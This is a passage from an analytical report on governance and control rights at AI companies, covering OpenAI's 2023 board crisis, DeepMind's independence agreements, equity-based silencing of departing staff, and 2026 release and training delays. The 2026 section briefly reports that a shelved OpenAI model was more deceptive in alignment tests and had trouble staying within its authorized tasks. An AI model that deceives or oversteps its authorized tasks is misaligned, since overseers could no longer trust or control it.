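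Microsoft could also have cut off OpenAI's computing. Altman had told an interviewer that summer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work. But Microsoft publicly reaffirmed the partnership on the day of the dismissal, and GeekWire's account of the court exhibits mentions no threat to withhold computing. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's servers probably weakened any plan to carry on without Microsoft's goodwill, though there is much better evidence that the job offer was a cause.

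Some staff might have accepted a financial loss to prevent a dangerous release, but the board did not ask them to. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. McCauley's testimony complicates that finding because she linked the board's doubts about oversight to the rising stakes for AI safety.

Financial incentives and poor communication probably both weakened the board's position. Employees' shares gave them a reason to leave, and Microsoft's offer gave them a safe way to do it. Because the board didn't explain the dismissal, it also lost the support of managers who might have argued its case. A clear explanation might have divided the staff, but it would not have removed the financial incentive.

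The directors still had their legal power, and one of them said during the crisis that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. But by Monday, refusing to reinstate Altman was likely to send nearly the whole team to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would control its work. Sutskever testified that he voted to bring Altman back because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

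### DeepMind's promises after a complete sale

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, negotiated limits on Google's control before Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $650 million. According to 9to5Google's summary of an investigation by the magazine 1843, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement would stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology unilaterally and give an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

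DeepMind never disclosed who sat on that board. Its founders spent years seeking more legal independence, including a structure like a nonprofit's, but The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed. Throughout, DeepMind depended for money on Google's parent, Alphabet, which in 2019 waived about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. After a further reorganization in 2026, several engineers told Fortune they feared that losing Hassabis would break down the firewall between DeepMind and Google. Google disputed this and said DeepMind kept its research autonomy (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026).

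The founders negotiated for independence after they had sold every share, when their main remaining threat was to resign. A founder who wants a promise of independence to last should get it before the sale, with an outside party who can enforce it and money that the buyer cannot withhold. The case does not prove that Google broke its contract, because the agreement is private and the ethics board's main power would begin only with AGI.

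### How equity can buy loyalty or silence

Shares give employees a reason to stay and to want the company to succeed, but the threat of losing them can also keep people from speaking out after they leave. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreements also barred signers from revealing that the restriction existed.

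Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign. He estimated that the equity at risk was about 85% of his family's net worth.

A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. A former employee who holds $2 million of shares and sees a 10% chance of losing them by speaking out faces an expected loss of $200,000, while a public warning mostly benefits other people. Silence also weakens a mission body, because its directors rely partly on current and former staff to learn what managers haven't told them.

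OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of the report. It said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity and never would. It also released former employees from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the promise was mutual. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature.

A private company can also apply the same pressure by excluding employees from share sales, since it usually decides who may take part. Excluded employees keep their shares but may have no buyer for them. Listing on a stock exchange mostly removes this power once any temporary limits on selling end. Anthropic's employees may therefore find it easier to criticize the company now that it is public, although those still working there have more to lose if the share price falls.

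### Costly restraint in 2026

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

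The decision became public less than six weeks before the first close of OpenAI's latest funding round. Investors therefore knew about the problem and still paid much more than in March, though less than OpenAI had sought. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Because the wait was short, the case is limited evidence of whether control rights would hold through a long and expensive delay.

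Anthropic's restraint came after it had raised the money in an offering that closed on November 20. Ten days later, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

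The delay costs Anthropic money even though it has the offering's proceeds. Its computing commitments for the year average about $8 billion every six weeks, whether or not it trains a model. The delay costs less than that, because the company can use much of the computing to serve customers or continue its smaller-scale research.

The safety benefit may be small too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of a six-week delay. Researchers can keep finding improvements during a pause and use them in the postponed run. The estimate excludes any benefit from better security, which could matter more than the postponement.

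These decisions are evidence that companies with outside investors can still show restraint. They are weak evidence that a mission body could impose it, because in the public accounts managers chose it themselves. Anthropic may have timed its announcement as it did because the new cash made a delay affordable, or because managers preferred to complete the sale first. A harder test would be whether a mission body could impose a long delay that managers opposed, at a company that urgently needed to raise money.

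### Do profit incentives erode a mission?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called the gradual loss of a company's social commitments under market pressure "amoral drift." They argued in 2017 that it can happen even when shareholders dislike harm, because each owns too little of the company to feel responsible for it. Suppose a bidder plans to make a company more profitable by polluting, and offers $10 a share above the market price. Someone with 1,000 shares gains $10,000 by selling. Even if that person would pay $1 million to prevent the pollution, refusing to sell is worth only $1 to them if their choice has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome. Most shareholders therefore sell, and directors who foresee such a bid start polluting first to keep their jobs.

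Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School applied the idea to OpenAI soon after the crisis. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he argued that even creative structures would struggle to contain the profit motive, and that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* focuses on "superstakeholders" rather than shareholders. These are employees and suppliers who have a large stake in future profits and provide something essential to the company. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary investors while giving equity to people with much more power to damage the business. The events of November 2023 fit this argument well, since the staff won without using votes and Microsoft's leverage came mainly from a job offer.

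The longer record gives the theory mixed support. OpenAI lifted its profit caps and disbanded its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, which worked on long-term safety. Rosie Campbell, a member of the AGI Readiness team, testified that OpenAI became more focused on products while she worked there. However, its founders were discussing for-profit structures in 2017, before it had any investors. Some of the apparent erosion may have come from the founders' own ambitions and the cost of computing.

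In 2025 two attorneys general got OpenAI's managers to drop their plan to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general did not need OpenAI's money, staff or computing power, so the pressures that defeated the board in 2023 had little effect on them. At Anthropic, the founders' majority blocks the kind of hostile bid Hart and Zingales describe, but it doesn't stop employees from leaving.

Research on other companies suggests that the erosion of control rights is not inevitable. The Harvard chapter cites studies in which foundation-owned companies, common in parts of Europe, were relatively successful financially and often kept their commitments. Separating the foundation's directors from the company's managers seemed to help. But Fried and Reiter point out that the missions of companies such as Novo Nordisk are closely aligned with investors' interests, so they rarely require a large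 financial sacrifice.

Fried and Reiter also argue that mission guardians can defeat their own mission as well as hurt investors. At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors decided in July 2021 to stop selling ice cream through the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever kept control of finances and operations, and in 2022 it gave the licensee everything it needed to continue selling there permanently. The directors ended up with the opposite of what they wanted. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.)

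Their second example is weaker. They suggest that the failed attempt to remove Altman may have made OpenAI less safe, because Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing ventures. But both had worked under Altman for years despite serious doubts and might have left anyway, and nobody can know what OpenAI would have done if its board had never acted.

A law might work better than one company's promise. Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. If every laboratory had a committee with real powers, employees who disliked their committee's decision could not escape similar oversight by changing employers. Each committee would still need accurate information and members willing to use their authority.

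| Case | Who held the right | Who opposed its use | What happened | What best explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2014–2021 | A promised ethics board, but only over AGI | Google resisted the founders' wider bid for independence | The talks failed | The founders had already sold the company and depended on Google's money |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2021–2022 | Independent directors, over the social mission | Unilever | Sales in Israel continued permanently | Unilever controlled operations and could work around the directors |
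| OpenAI's dismissal of Altman, 2023 | The nonprofit's board | Staff, investors and Microsoft | Altman returned and most of the directors left | A credible mass departure, made more likely by the board's silence |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | OpenAI, over former employees' equity | Former employees | OpenAI withdrew the terms | Publicity at a company that has to attract staff |
| OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control, 2025 | Two attorneys general, who could go to court | OpenAI's managers at first | The nonprofit kept control | The attorneys general did not depend on OpenAI |
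| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's managers | No one publicly | OpenAI shelved the model and released a later one in November | Managers chose a short delay, and investors kept paying |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Anthropic's managers | No one publicly | Pretraining moved back by at least six weeks | Managers wanted the delay and had just raised the cash to afford it |
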